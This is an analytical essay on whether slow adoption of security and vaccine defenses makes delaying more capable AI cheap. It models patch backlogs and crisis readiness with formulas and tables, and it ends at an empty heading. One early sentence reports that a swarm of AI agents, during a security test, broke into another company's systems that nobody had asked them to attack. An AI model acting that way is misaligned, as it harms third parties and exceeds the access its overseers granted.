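# Does Slow Adoption of Defenses Make Delaying AI Cheap?

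## The dispute over slowing AI and forgone defenses

Throughout 2026, AI companies, politicians and their critics have argued about whether to slow the development of more capable AI models. People who favor slowing down mostly point to dangers from the models themselves. One of their opponents' objections, the forgone-defenses argument, is that slowing AI would leave the world without better security defenses for longer. More capable AI could help defenders find flaws in software before attackers do, design vaccines against engineered viruses, and catch AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

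The reply to this argument starts from the premise that defenders are slow to adopt the tools they already have. It concerns a *capability delay*, a period in which more capable AI models arrive later than they otherwise would while existing models stay in use.

### The argument and the reply

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (August 2026) criticizes both mild and strict plans for slowing AI. It argues that cyberattacks are commonplace, so "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe describes what such tools might do. He imagines a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, all finding and fixing bugs in an organization's code.

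The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument to engineered disease in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers" if it shared human aims, and that people remain exposed to those dangers until it arrives. For example, it could develop a vaccine against a virus built to evade existing ones.

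Misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, are the remaining threat. In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. One defense against such a swarm would be a more trustworthy AI that watches it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects well-directed AI systems to be "among our best tools for defending" against careless or malicious AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) adds that AI systems can do alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, for which human researchers are "too scarce and slow". Yet Amodei wants a slower pace, and Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, defends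 restraint. Supporters and opponents of slowing AI both accept that it helps defenders, but they disagree about what this implies for the pace of development.

The adoption reply is that defenders run short of people and procedures for checking, approving, producing and installing defenses before they run short of AI that can find or design them. Defenders would therefore lose little if more capable models came later while existing ones stayed in use, because they could not have used the extra output in time.

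### Pacing and pausing in 2026

The debate took its present form in July 2026 with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The letter's one mention of defense is that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures". The signatories therefore see the added time as something defenders can use, whereas in the forgone-defenses argument it is a loss.

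Some signatories were more specific. Dawn Song of Meta commented that AI agents can now discover and exploit flaws in real software, and that without safeguards this could allow cyberattacks at scale. Drake Thomas of Anthropic listed what he would do with slower development, in a comment included in Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of the debate, *The Pacing of the Frontier*. His list includes stronger mechanisms for controlling AI systems and "getting civilizational biosecurity preparedness in order". In the same round-up, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argues that the gaps between model releases used to give people time to strengthen their infrastructure, and that those gaps are shrinking. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at cyberattack and defense. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of organizations under Project Glasswing, the program Lawfare discusses. Hammond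 warns that defenders have little time before anyone can download a comparable model.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the signatories' theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slower advance "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" but added that pacing does not mean halting training. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers, so extra time would have taught them little. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment work and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he again rejected stopping or pausing.

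Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a narrower pause, in which a single company stops its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and to products. This bears on the adoption reply, since staff who work on products could make existing models easier for defenders to use. Mowshowitz similarly predicted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that a milder shift of resources toward safety would spread existing AI more widely.

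The critics object for different reasons. The Free Beacon essay favors helping Americans "stay ahead in identifying and fixing vulnerabilities" over letting other countries overtake them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild, asks what use security measures would be against machines that improve themselves. The technology analyst Ben Thompson also opposes pacing, but in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) he observes that models have improved so fast that "overhangs" have formed, and that slower improvement would shrink them. Thompson is writing about the strategy of AI companies, but the adoption reply also depends on a gap between what models can do and what people do with them.

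The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* objects that when companies offer their best models only to selected customers, everyone else loses the chance to scan their code now. Saxe makes a similar objection. Project Glasswing was an attempt at *differential access*, which means giving defenders earlier or better access to an AI capability than attackers have, and the complaint is that it left most defenders out. That loss comes from withholding a model that already exists. A capability delay leaves existing models in use, so evidence about restricted access does not directly measure the harm a delay would cause.

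### From an AI capability to protection

A *defensive pipeline* is the series of steps that leads from an AI capability to protection in use. Upstream steps discover or design a defense, and downstream steps check it, approve or repair it, produce it and install it. *Adoption*, or uptake, means all the downstream steps, ending when those the defense should protect are using it.

Hospitals use programs to exchange patient records. A flaw in such a program is a *vulnerability* if an attacker can use it to do something the owner has not permitted, such as reading the records. An AI model or a person might find the flaw by reading the code or by feeding the program strange inputs until it malfunctions. Someone then has to verify it, because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless. The finder reports it privately to the *maintainer*, the person or team responsible for the program's code,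 which for some widely used software means a few volunteers. The maintainer writes a *patch* (a change to the code that removes the flaw), tests that it breaks nothing else, and publishes it.

A patch protects a hospital only after the hospital's own staff install it. They may have to wait for a night when the system can go offline, or for the maker of a connected device to confirm that the update will not disable it. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, because nobody has updated the other software on it. The computer is a symbol, and he does not identify the airport, but he has ordinary obstacles in mind, namely approval boards, yearly budgets and risk assessments of suppliers. Security teams have long found, disclosed and patched vulnerabilities in sequence,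 over weeks and months. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* calls that routine "fundamentally broken" now that AI speeds up discovery and repair lags behind.

A vaccine goes through a different series of steps. Researchers design it by choosing a part of the virus that the immune system can learn to recognize and a way to present it to the body. They test it in animals and then in people, starting with a small group to look for harm, then larger groups to settle the dose, and finally thousands of volunteers to see whether those who received it fall ill less often than those who did not. A regulator reviews the results and, in a declared emergency, may grant an *emergency authorization*, which legally permits the use of a medical product on less evidence than full approval needs. Manufacturers make the doses and check each batch, and health workers give them. Some of these steps can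 overlap, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines, but none can be skipped.

A maintainer can copy a finished patch to a million machines at almost no cost, while every dose of vaccine needs materials, a factory and someone to inject it. In both pipelines, though, a faster first step may not make the whole process much faster. If AI cuts vaccine design from three weeks to one day, it saves 20 days in a process whose trials last many months.

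The same holds for volume. Suppose that each week AI models find, and engineers verify, 100 vulnerabilities in a group of programs whose maintainers can write only 20 patches a week. Patching is then the *binding constraint*, the step that limits the whole pipeline's output at a given time. The other 80 vulnerabilities join a *backlog*, a stock of items that have passed one step and are waiting for the next. If a better model doubles verified findings to 200 a week, the maintainers still write 20 patches, and the backlog grows by 180 a week instead of 80.

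The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the better model only finds flaws. It might also pick out the 20 most dangerous ones or write patches itself. According to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), AI agents found and patched previously unknown vulnerabilities in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. So anyone making the adoption reply has to show both that a backlog exists and that better models would not speed up the step where it formed.

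### Where the adoption reply comes from

No author seems to have set out the whole adoption reply, including its conditions, for all three threats. A reader has to reconstruct it from several people, some of whom would reject its conclusion.

David Bianco, of Cisco's security research group Talos, comes closest. Bianco (2026), in *Should you care about an "AI slowdown?"*, predicts that a slowdown would not have "much of an impact on cybersecurity". He argues that models are already very good, that the newest ones bring only incremental gains in this field, and that defenders' ability to use them has arguably fallen behind. Many organizations also still neglect basic measures, such as keeping an inventory of their machines and limiting what each account may do. He offers a practitioner's judgment in a newsletter, without measurements, and expressly declines to judge AI's effects on bioterrorism.

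Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, points out that some bugs can be recognized only by someone who knows what a program is for and who should be allowed to do what. Modern programs also run across several organizations that do not share their code. Better models alone would not remove either obstacle. But Saxe grants that other bugs are easy to find and fix without such knowledge, and delaying AI could still postpone those fixes.

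None of these writers discusses vaccines. For engineered disease, the reply has to depend on how long trials, manufacturing and vaccination take compared with vaccine design.

The argument from slow adoption fits misaligned AI least well. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on the alignment and control projects he considers critical. He thought that only a change of priorities by the company's leaders could close the gap fast enough. If his rough figure is right, a shortage of assigned researchers holds this defense back, and OpenAI could ease that shortage without a better model. But these researchers are still looking for methods that work, not waiting for finished ones to be adopted, and a more capable AI research assistant might speed up their search.

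### Three questions that people run together

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether faster AI helps defense at all, whether a delay of a given length significantly weakens defense, and whether delay is good on balance.

There is little doubt that AI can help defense. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI can transform American cyber defenses "with sufficient coordination and action". Someone can accept this thesis and still think that defenders would lose little from a year's delay, because the coordination will take longer than a year. Saxe himself hopes that AI will at last give defenders the advantage, and says that the hard work is turning models into reliable defensive labor.

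Whether delay is good on balance depends on much besides defense. Carlsmith weighs the safety gained against the benefits postponed and the danger that restraint concentrates power or cedes ground to authoritarian states. The formal model in Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people now alive. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if the launch goes well. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about eight months, rising to more than nine years if the initial risk is 50 percent. The prospect of medicine that reverses aging drives these results. The model would still favor an early launch in many cases even if delay did not harm defenders at all, so its results don't measure how much delay harms defense.

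The reply about slow adoption addresses only how much defense a delay would forgo, which is the question considered from here on. The answer depends partly on whether a delay also holds back attackers, since the National Academies expect near-term advances in AI to favor attackers. It also depends on the length of the delay, and the proposals of 2026 differ widely. Hammond wants buffers between jumps in capability, Amodei speaks of a year or two, and Lifland of many years. A backlog of verified flaws that would keep maintainers busy through a six-month delay could run out long before the end of a ten-year one.

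## The case that delay costs defenders little

A simple calculation from factory management can show whether a backlog would outlast a delay. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Goal*, a set of lecture slides on Eliyahu Goldratt's 1984 business novel of that name, describes a production line with three departments. Department A can process 100 units a week, B 75 and C 110. Every unit has to pass through all three, so the line produces 75 units a week. More capacity in A would only lengthen the queue in front of B, just as extra discoveries lengthened the queue for the software maintainers.

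Suppose each finished unit earns $100. Spending $100,000 to raise B's capacity by 25 units a week brings in another $130,000 a year, so the investment pays for itself in about nine months. The same money spent on A earns nothing because, according to the slides, saving time at a step other than the bottleneck doesn't increase output.

The principle also applies when capacity falls. If A slowed from 100 units a week to 80, the line would still produce 75. If A stopped altogether, B could keep working for a while on the units already waiting. In the adoption reply, department A is the AI that discovers flaws or designs vaccines, and department B is the people who approve and install the results.

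The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) argues that finding flaws faster helps only those who can repair them. Many organizations run purchased products that they cannot modify and custom programs that nobody there still understands. For them, the industry group concludes, AI produces only "a more accurate backlog" of unrepaired flaws. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Just Gave Defenders a Firehose*, an opinion piece from April 2026, applies the point to Project Glasswing, arguing that Anthropic was speeding up the front of a pipeline "already choking at the back end". It estimates that a mid-sized company already has thousands of known flaws in working systems, some of them years old, because other departments control the software and business managers will not accept downtime.

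### What a delay costs

Suppose a hospital group's staff can install *d* patches a month and have a backlog of *B* patches. Software makers supply *u* new patches a month, more than the staff can install. A delay in AI then cuts the supply to *u′* for *D* months.

Without the delay, the staff would install *dD* patches over the period, since they would never run out of work. With the delay, they can install no more than the *B* patches that were waiting plus the *u′D* that arrive. If this total is at least *dD*, they install as many as they would have anyway. If it is smaller, they fall short by the difference:

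lost installations = max(0, (*d* − *u′*)*D* − *B*)

The backlog of patches waiting for installation shrinks by (*d* − *u′*) each month. If this number is positive, the delay does not reduce installations until *B*/(*d* − *u′*) months have passed, after which it reduces them by (*d* − *u′*) a month. If it is zero or negative, the backlog never shrinks, and the delay does not reduce installations however long it lasts.

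Now suppose the staff installs 20 patches a month, 240 are waiting at the start, and 100 new ones arrive each month before the delay.

| New patches during the delay | Length of delay | Needed from the backlog waiting for installation | Lost installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 240 | 0 |
| None | 18 months | 360 | 120 |
| 10 a month | 18 months | 180 | 0 |
| 10 a month | 30 months | 300 | 60 |
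| 50 a month | Any | None | 0 |

A complete stop in new patches doesn't reduce installations for the first year, but each further month means 20 fewer. Halving the supply from 100 patches a month to 50 never reduces installations, however long it lasts, because 50 is still more than the 20 that staff can install. The backlog grows by 30 a month instead of 80.

A capability delay would affect defenders less than a complete stop, because existing models would stay in use and keep finding flaws. If today's models lead to 100 patches a month and the next generation would have led to 200, the delay keeps the supply at 100, five times the 20 that the staff can install. The supply might fall later, once today's models had found most of the flaws they could find, but the backlog would shrink only if the supply fell below 20 a month.

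A delay also leaves fewer patches waiting to be installed, but this would matter only if installation suddenly became much faster, as it might in a crisis. After a year's complete stop no patches are waiting, whereas 1,200 would have been without the stop. Those 1,200 would have protected nobody while they waited, and if the supply returns to 100 a month, the staff are fully occupied again at once.

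The case is even stronger if new findings take up the time of the people who install the fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff have 200 hours a month and need one hour to assess each new patch and eight hours to install one. If 40 patches arrive in a month, the staff have 160 hours left and install 20. If 80 arrive they install 15, and if 120 arrive they install only 10. A slower supply would then leave the hospitals better protected, at least until the backlog ran out. A sensible manager would stop assessing patches that nobody has time to install, but security teams do report a similar problem with alerts, where large numbers of false alarms delay the review of real ones.

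### Why uptake might be slow

The arithmetic applies only if downstream steps limit defense and will not speed up soon. The best-known general argument for this comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from making products, deciding to use them, and *diffusion*, the wider process through which use spreads. They argue that the pace at which people, organizations and laws change limits diffusion, which took decades for earlier general-purpose technologies.

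Their main historical case is electricity, which barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers.

Adoption is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that comes too late to be much use as a warning. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods is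 "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the bottlenecks in place.

Their evidence on the use of AI itself is more open to dispute. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, though its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. The two findings are compatible because people can start using a chatbot the day it is released without changing how their office works. Changes in how an office works matter more for defense, since a hospital with thousands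 of employees who use chatbots may still take three months to install a patch.

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his own site in September 2026, Marcus Hutchins argues that the cybersecurity defenses organizations need already exist and that "absolutely none of them require AI". Hutchins is the researcher who stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself across the world's computers in 2017 and locked their files for ransom.

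Hutchins gives the example of an attacker who has taken over one office computer and wants to reach the rest of the network. Windows can keep a scrambled form of a user's password in memory, and many systems accept the scrambled form in place of the password. If a technician with broad privileges has logged in to fix a problem, the attacker can copy the technician's scrambled password and use it to get into other machines. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps these scrambled passwords in a sealed area that the attacker cannot read. Another feature, LAPS, gives every machine its own administrator password, so that one stolen password does not open them all. Firewall rules can stop office computers from connecting to one another. Hutchins says organizations often don't take these measures because executives see them as slow, expensive and disruptive.

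He also gives a small-scale example of the bottleneck argument. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminal attackers took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer to another one or to gain higher privileges. If an organization takes 30 minutes to lock stolen accounts and isolate infected machines, an average attacker gets there first even if an AI system detects the break-in within a millisecond. In many organizations this response takes days because other departments have to discuss it first.

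Hutchins, who has studied criminal groups for more than a decade, is criticizing companies that sell AI for responding to attacks, not people who oppose a slowdown. His argument still supports the adoption reply. If unused measures would stop most intrusions, defenders already have many protections they could install, and none of them depends on the next model. The argument is weaker for software makers, because a hospital can switch on Credential Guard but can't repair an undiscovered flaw in Windows.

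The *International AI Safety Report* says that defenders in critical sectors, where a failure could cut off power or water, find AI tools in particular hard to adopt because there are no standard methods for checking their quality. Attackers do not need that assurance. The report does not conclude that a delay would do defenders little harm, but that might follow. Without an accepted way to check AI tools, a power company would find next year's as hard to adopt as today's, and standards bodies could use the delay to develop one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats Bianco's point about neglected basic measures and expresses doubt that better AI defenses would spread in time.

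### What the calculation assumes

The calculation rests on five assumptions: all defenders form one pipeline, all patches are interchangeable, installation runs at a steady rate, waiting patches keep their value, and the installation rate does not depend on progress at earlier steps. People who think delay does defenders serious harm reject at least one of these. Those who emphasize crises reject the steady rate, and those who argue that the limiting step changes over time and between defenders reject the other four.

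The assumption of a single pipeline is the easiest to doubt. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a modern team with automated systems may install a patch within hours, a team that maintains an old program by hand may need months, and a factory may have to halt production to patch at all. Even the critic of Project Glasswing in Security Boulevard concedes that the forty-odd organizations in the program, including Microsoft and Google, mostly have the engineers and the authority to act on what the model finds. A team that installs every patch in the month it arrives has no backlog. If its supply falls from 100 patches a month to 50, it installs 50 fewer each month from the start, a loss that an average over all defenders would hide.

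New defenses are not interchangeable with those already waiting if a better model finds more dangerous flaws or identifies which of the 240 patches to install first. Waiting defenses can also lose their value, as when a virus changes so much that a vaccine designed last year no longer works against it.

A 2019 study of about 300 organizations is evidence against the steady rate. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol 3* compared the number of flaws open in each organization's systems with the number closed each month. Organizations with ten times as many open flaws closed roughly ten times as many. Cyentia reports that a typical organization, large or small, fixed about one in ten of its open flaws a month.

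If a single organization behaved this way over time, the hospital group, with 240 patches waiting, would install 24 in the first month, close to the 20 in the original example. After that, the number would rise and fall with the backlog. The hospitals would install about 655 patches over the year if 100 new ones arrived each month, but only about 172 if none did. A complete stop in new patches, which didn't reduce installations under a fixed capacity, would now reduce them by about 480.

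However, Cyentia's study does not establish that organizations behave this way, because it compares different organizations, and larger ones have both more flaws and more people to fix them. A small hospital given ten times as many patches would not gain ten times the staff. The study does show that we cannot infer a fixed capacity from a single month's figures. Choosing between the two rules would require following the same organizations as their supply of patches rose or fell.

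More capable AI casts the most doubt on the last assumption, that upstream progress does not affect the rate of installation. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among defenders' disadvantages, but also suggests that AI could help defenders adopt patches faster by raising confidence in fixes and helping to install them. A single new model might then raise both *u* and *d*, and a delay would postpone both improvements. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further and denies that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists.

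How much this matters depends on why installation is slow. If staff lack time to test patches, a better model could do the testing. If a hospital director refuses to take the records system offline on a weekday, a better model can perhaps shorten the interruption, but the director must still approve it. The adoption reply is strongest when installation is held up by a decision like the director's, and Hutchins's example of executives who put off known measures suggests that such obstacles are common.

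### A short delay and a useless technology

The pipeline argument implies only that a short delay does defenders little harm. It does not support the stronger conclusion, which some also draw, that faster AI has no defensive value and so a delay of any length does defenders no harm.

The hospital example refutes the strong version of the argument, because an 18-month stop means 120 fewer installations even though all five assumptions hold. The factory example shows why. Extra capacity in department A is worthless while B can process only 75 units a week. But if the owner raises B to 110, A's 100 units a week become the limit, and raising A to 110 adds ten units to the line's output. According to the slides, once a constraint is broken "there will be a new one". So better discovery becomes more valuable with every improvement in installation. Most proponents of the adoption reply urge hospitals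 to patch faster, which would bring them closer to the point at which a delay in AI would start to hurt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept the strong conclusion either. The essay that calls the speed of AI methods not directly relevant also warns that restricting AI development "could backfire", because defenders need powerful AI to find flaws before attackers do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labor market, but their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They add that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organization to slowly adopt AI. They allow that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that government testing before release could give defenders time to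 prepare. But they expect to gain a few months at most, and would rather spend money on making schools, hospitals and power grids harder to attack. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology.

How long a delay can last before it does harm depends on the defender. For the hospital group, a complete stop in supply can last 12 months. If a defender has spare staff and no backlog of defenses to install, even a fall in supply does some harm in the first month. Defense against misaligned AI is closer to the second case, because researchers are still searching for methods that work.

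## The case for having defenses ready before a crisis

In the last calculation, hospital staff install 20 patches a month whatever happens, but in an emergency they would probably install many more. A director who refused to take the records system offline on a weekday might agree at once if attackers had just locked a neighboring hospital's files. The readiness objection to the adoption reply starts from this possibility. *Readiness* is the stock of defenses, and of methods for making them quickly, that exists when a crisis begins. If a crisis removes the obstacles to installation, this stock determines how much protection people get, and delaying AI may have made it smaller.

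### Neglect in ordinary times and haste in a crisis

People who make this objection can accept that organizations are normally slow to adopt defenses. Preparation costs money and disrupts work today, while its benefit is that a disaster does not happen.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of it prevented an estimated $15 of damage. Healy and Malhotra suggest this is because journalists cover rescues more than flood barriers, the benefits may arrive after a president has left office, and nobody can observe the damage that a barrier prevented. Only 3 percent of federal disaster spending from 1985 to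 2010 went to preparedness, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

Voters may not be the reason governments spend too little on disaster preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* agrees that governments underspend on it, but reports that legislators underestimate public support for it.

Vaccine funding follows a similar pattern. Scientists have known for more than 20 years about Nipah, a deadly virus that bats can pass to people. But *Nipah@20* describes their long struggle to persuade governments to pay for vaccines against such threats. Funding for coronavirus vaccines surged after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Fleming, Smith and colleagues tracked the grants through 2025 and found that they later fell steeply, especially in the United States.

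A crisis can also speed up the downstream steps. According to Lawfare, after customers and policymakers pressed Microsoft to make Windows safer in the early 2000s, 8,500 of its employees stopped working on new features, and security engineers spent two months retraining staff.

People in a hurry tend to use what they already have. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, an essay urging AI policy groups to write emergency plans, notes that after the September 11 attacks, the US government turned older reports on intelligence reform into law. Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Governments could agree on the amendment relatively quickly because a draft already existed. These cases concern laws and treaties, but a hospital in a crisis can likewise use only the software patches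 that already exist.

### A crisis in month 12

The hospital group begins with 240 patches waiting to be installed, receives 100 new ones a month and installs 20. Without a delay, the backlog reaches 1,200 after a year. When a crisis then begins, the group hires contractors, postpones other work and lets its systems go offline during the day. This allows it to install 200 patches a month for six months, or 1,200 in total.

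The number installed during the crisis is the smaller of two quantities, the places *C* and the patches available, which are the stock *S* plus the new arrivals *P*:

installed in the crisis = min(*C*, *S* + *P*)

| Supply of new patches | Waiting for installation when the crisis begins | Arriving during the crisis | Installed during the crisis | Lost installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a month throughout | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |
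| None for 12 months, then 100 a month | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 50 a month throughout | 600 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| 50 a month for 12 months, then 100 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 |

Neither the full stop nor the slowdown reduces installations in the first 12 months. During the crisis, the full stop reduces them by 600 and the slowdown by 300. If supply returns to 100 a month as soon as the crisis begins, the slowdown doesn't reduce installations at all.

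### The expected cost

The crisis may never come, so the loss it would cause has to be multiplied by its probability. If there is a 5 percent chance of the crisis in month 12, the expected loss from the full stop is 5 percent of 600, or 30 installations, which the staff complete in six weeks of ordinary work. The expected loss from the slowdown that lasts through the crisis is 15 installations, or about three weeks' work.

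This counts an installation in a crisis as equal to any other. A patch is worth more when attackers are actively looking for machines that lack it, so let *w* be the value of an installation during the crisis relative to an ordinary one. With *p* for the probability of the crisis and *L* for the installations lost in it:

expected cost = *p* × *w* × *L*

For the full stop, the cost in months of ordinary work is:

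| Chance of the crisis | Equal value (*w* = 1) | Five times the value | Twenty times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 percent | 1.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 20 percent | 6 | 30 | 120 |

The expected loss equals a year of ordinary work when *p* × *w* reaches 0.4. To reach that threshold, crisis installations would have to be worth eight times as much as ordinary ones if the chance of a crisis is 5 percent, and forty times as much if it is 1 percent.

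Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 percent. *Global health 2050* reports a chance of almost one in four over a decade, which is nearly 3 percent a year if the risk is constant. The lower figure is based on records of epidemics since 1600, so it excludes any added danger from people using AI to engineer viruses.

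Protection can be very valuable in a pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2021, the capacity to make one course of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $5,800 to society. The vaccines sold for between $6 and $40. This comparison makes a weight of 20 or more believable for vaccines, though it does not give a value for *w*.

The timing of the crisis also matters. If supply resumes in month 12, before the crisis, the stock of waiting patches grows back by 80 a month and reaches 600 after seven and a half months. Those patches and the 600 that arrive during the crisis are enough to fill all 1,200 places. A one-year stop therefore leaves the hospitals short for less than 20 months, provided that supply also resumes at once if the crisis strikes during the stop. With a 1 percent annual risk, the chance of a crisis in that period is under 2 percent, and the expected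 loss is fewer than ten installations before any weighting. A supporter of delay can reasonably call that small, but would have to explain why the loss should not be given a weight of 100.

### Waiting defenses as options

The earlier calculation gave no value to patches that were waiting to be installed, because they protected nobody. But economists would say that these patches had *option value*, the value of being able to do something later if it becomes worthwhile. *Counting the costs of COVID-19* (2020) makes this point about treatments that might arrive during an epidemic, arguing that their benefit is uncertain but "it is irrational to assign them no value."

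With a 5 percent chance of the crisis and equal weights, each of the first 600 waiting patches is worth a twentieth of an installation. Further patches are worth nothing, because patches that arrive during the crisis will fill the remaining places. Adding to a backlog therefore has no option value once the backlog is large enough for the worst crisis that defenders expect.

Supporters of a slower pace can also argue from option value. The OECD describes *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Waiting to learn more about the model's dangers therefore preserves an option, as a stock of patches does. Option value is a reason to count what a delay gives up, but it does not by itself favor speed.

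### Stock that expires or does not fit

One reply is that defenses made in advance may be useless by the time they are needed. Governments learned this from stockpiling antiviral drugs against pandemic influenza. The United Kingdom ordered 14.6 million courses, enough for almost a quarter of its people, and Siddiqui and Edmunds (2008), in *Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic*, warned that the drugs' limited shelf life could make a long-term stockpile expensive. Elbe, Roemer-Mahler and Long (2014), in *Securing circulation pharmaceutically*, describe the public controversy the stockpiles caused across Europe when the 2009 pandemic turned out to be mild. According to *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, governments now face more multimillion-dollar decisions as large stocks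 near their expiry dates.

A stockpile can be a good investment even if some of it is wasted. Siddiqui and Edmunds still found it cost-effective to store enough drugs for every patient. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* calculated that a stockpile saves the economy money as long as pandemics come more often than once in 80 years. At least 31 pandemics occurred in the past 400 years, or about one every 13 years.

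A patch becomes useless if a hospital replaces the program it repairs. Suppose that half the waiting patches are useless when the crisis begins and that the staff can tell which ones. Without a delay, 600 good patches remain from the stock and 600 more arrive, enough to fill every place. The full stop still prevents 600 installations. The slowdown to 50 a month now prevents 600 instead of 300, because only 300 good patches remain and 300 arrive. So a delay can prevent more installations when a moderate share of the stock becomes useless. The adoption reply becomes stronger only when nearly all the old stock is useless, and even then the slowdown prevents 300 installations if it continues through the crisis.

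A defense may also be in perfect condition but not match the threat. Saul Faust, who led a trial of a new coronavirus vaccine, said in EMJ's *AI-Designed ‘Universal’ Sarbeco Coronavirus Vaccine* that viruses change continuously and that vaccines "may be poorly matched" by the time people receive them. The trial vaccine is meant to solve this by protecting against a whole group of viruses. It produced immune responses to the viruses that cause COVID-19 and SARS and to related bat viruses. If better AI designs broader defenses, delaying it makes stockpiled defenses less likely to match a new threat.

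### Restarting once the crisis begins

A delay could be lifted in an emergency, and the table already assumes that after the full stop, supply returns to 100 patches a month on the first day of the crisis. Each month spent restarting would reduce installations by another 100, so with a three-month restart the hospitals would install only 300 of a possible 1,200.

How long a restart takes depends on what the delay postponed. A company that has trained a model but not released it could give defenders access within days. If it has not trained the model, defenders may have to wait months for training and testing. Restarting factories is slower still. Glennerster and colleagues explain that vaccine production lines take months to set up, technicians have to learn to run each one, and regulators must approve every site.

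Their study contains the most detailed calculation of the value of readiness, comparing building vaccine factories and supplies in advance with waiting until a pandemic starts. Spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterward would make it possible to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months. The expected net gain over waiting is more than $500 billion.

This is strong evidence for preparing early, but much weaker evidence against slowing AI. It took roughly two years from the detection of COVID-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world, and most of that time went into expanding production. Governments can pay for factories while AI capabilities are delayed, and if factory capacity limits supply, a better AI model for designing vaccines would not replace the factories.

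### Crises that leave no time

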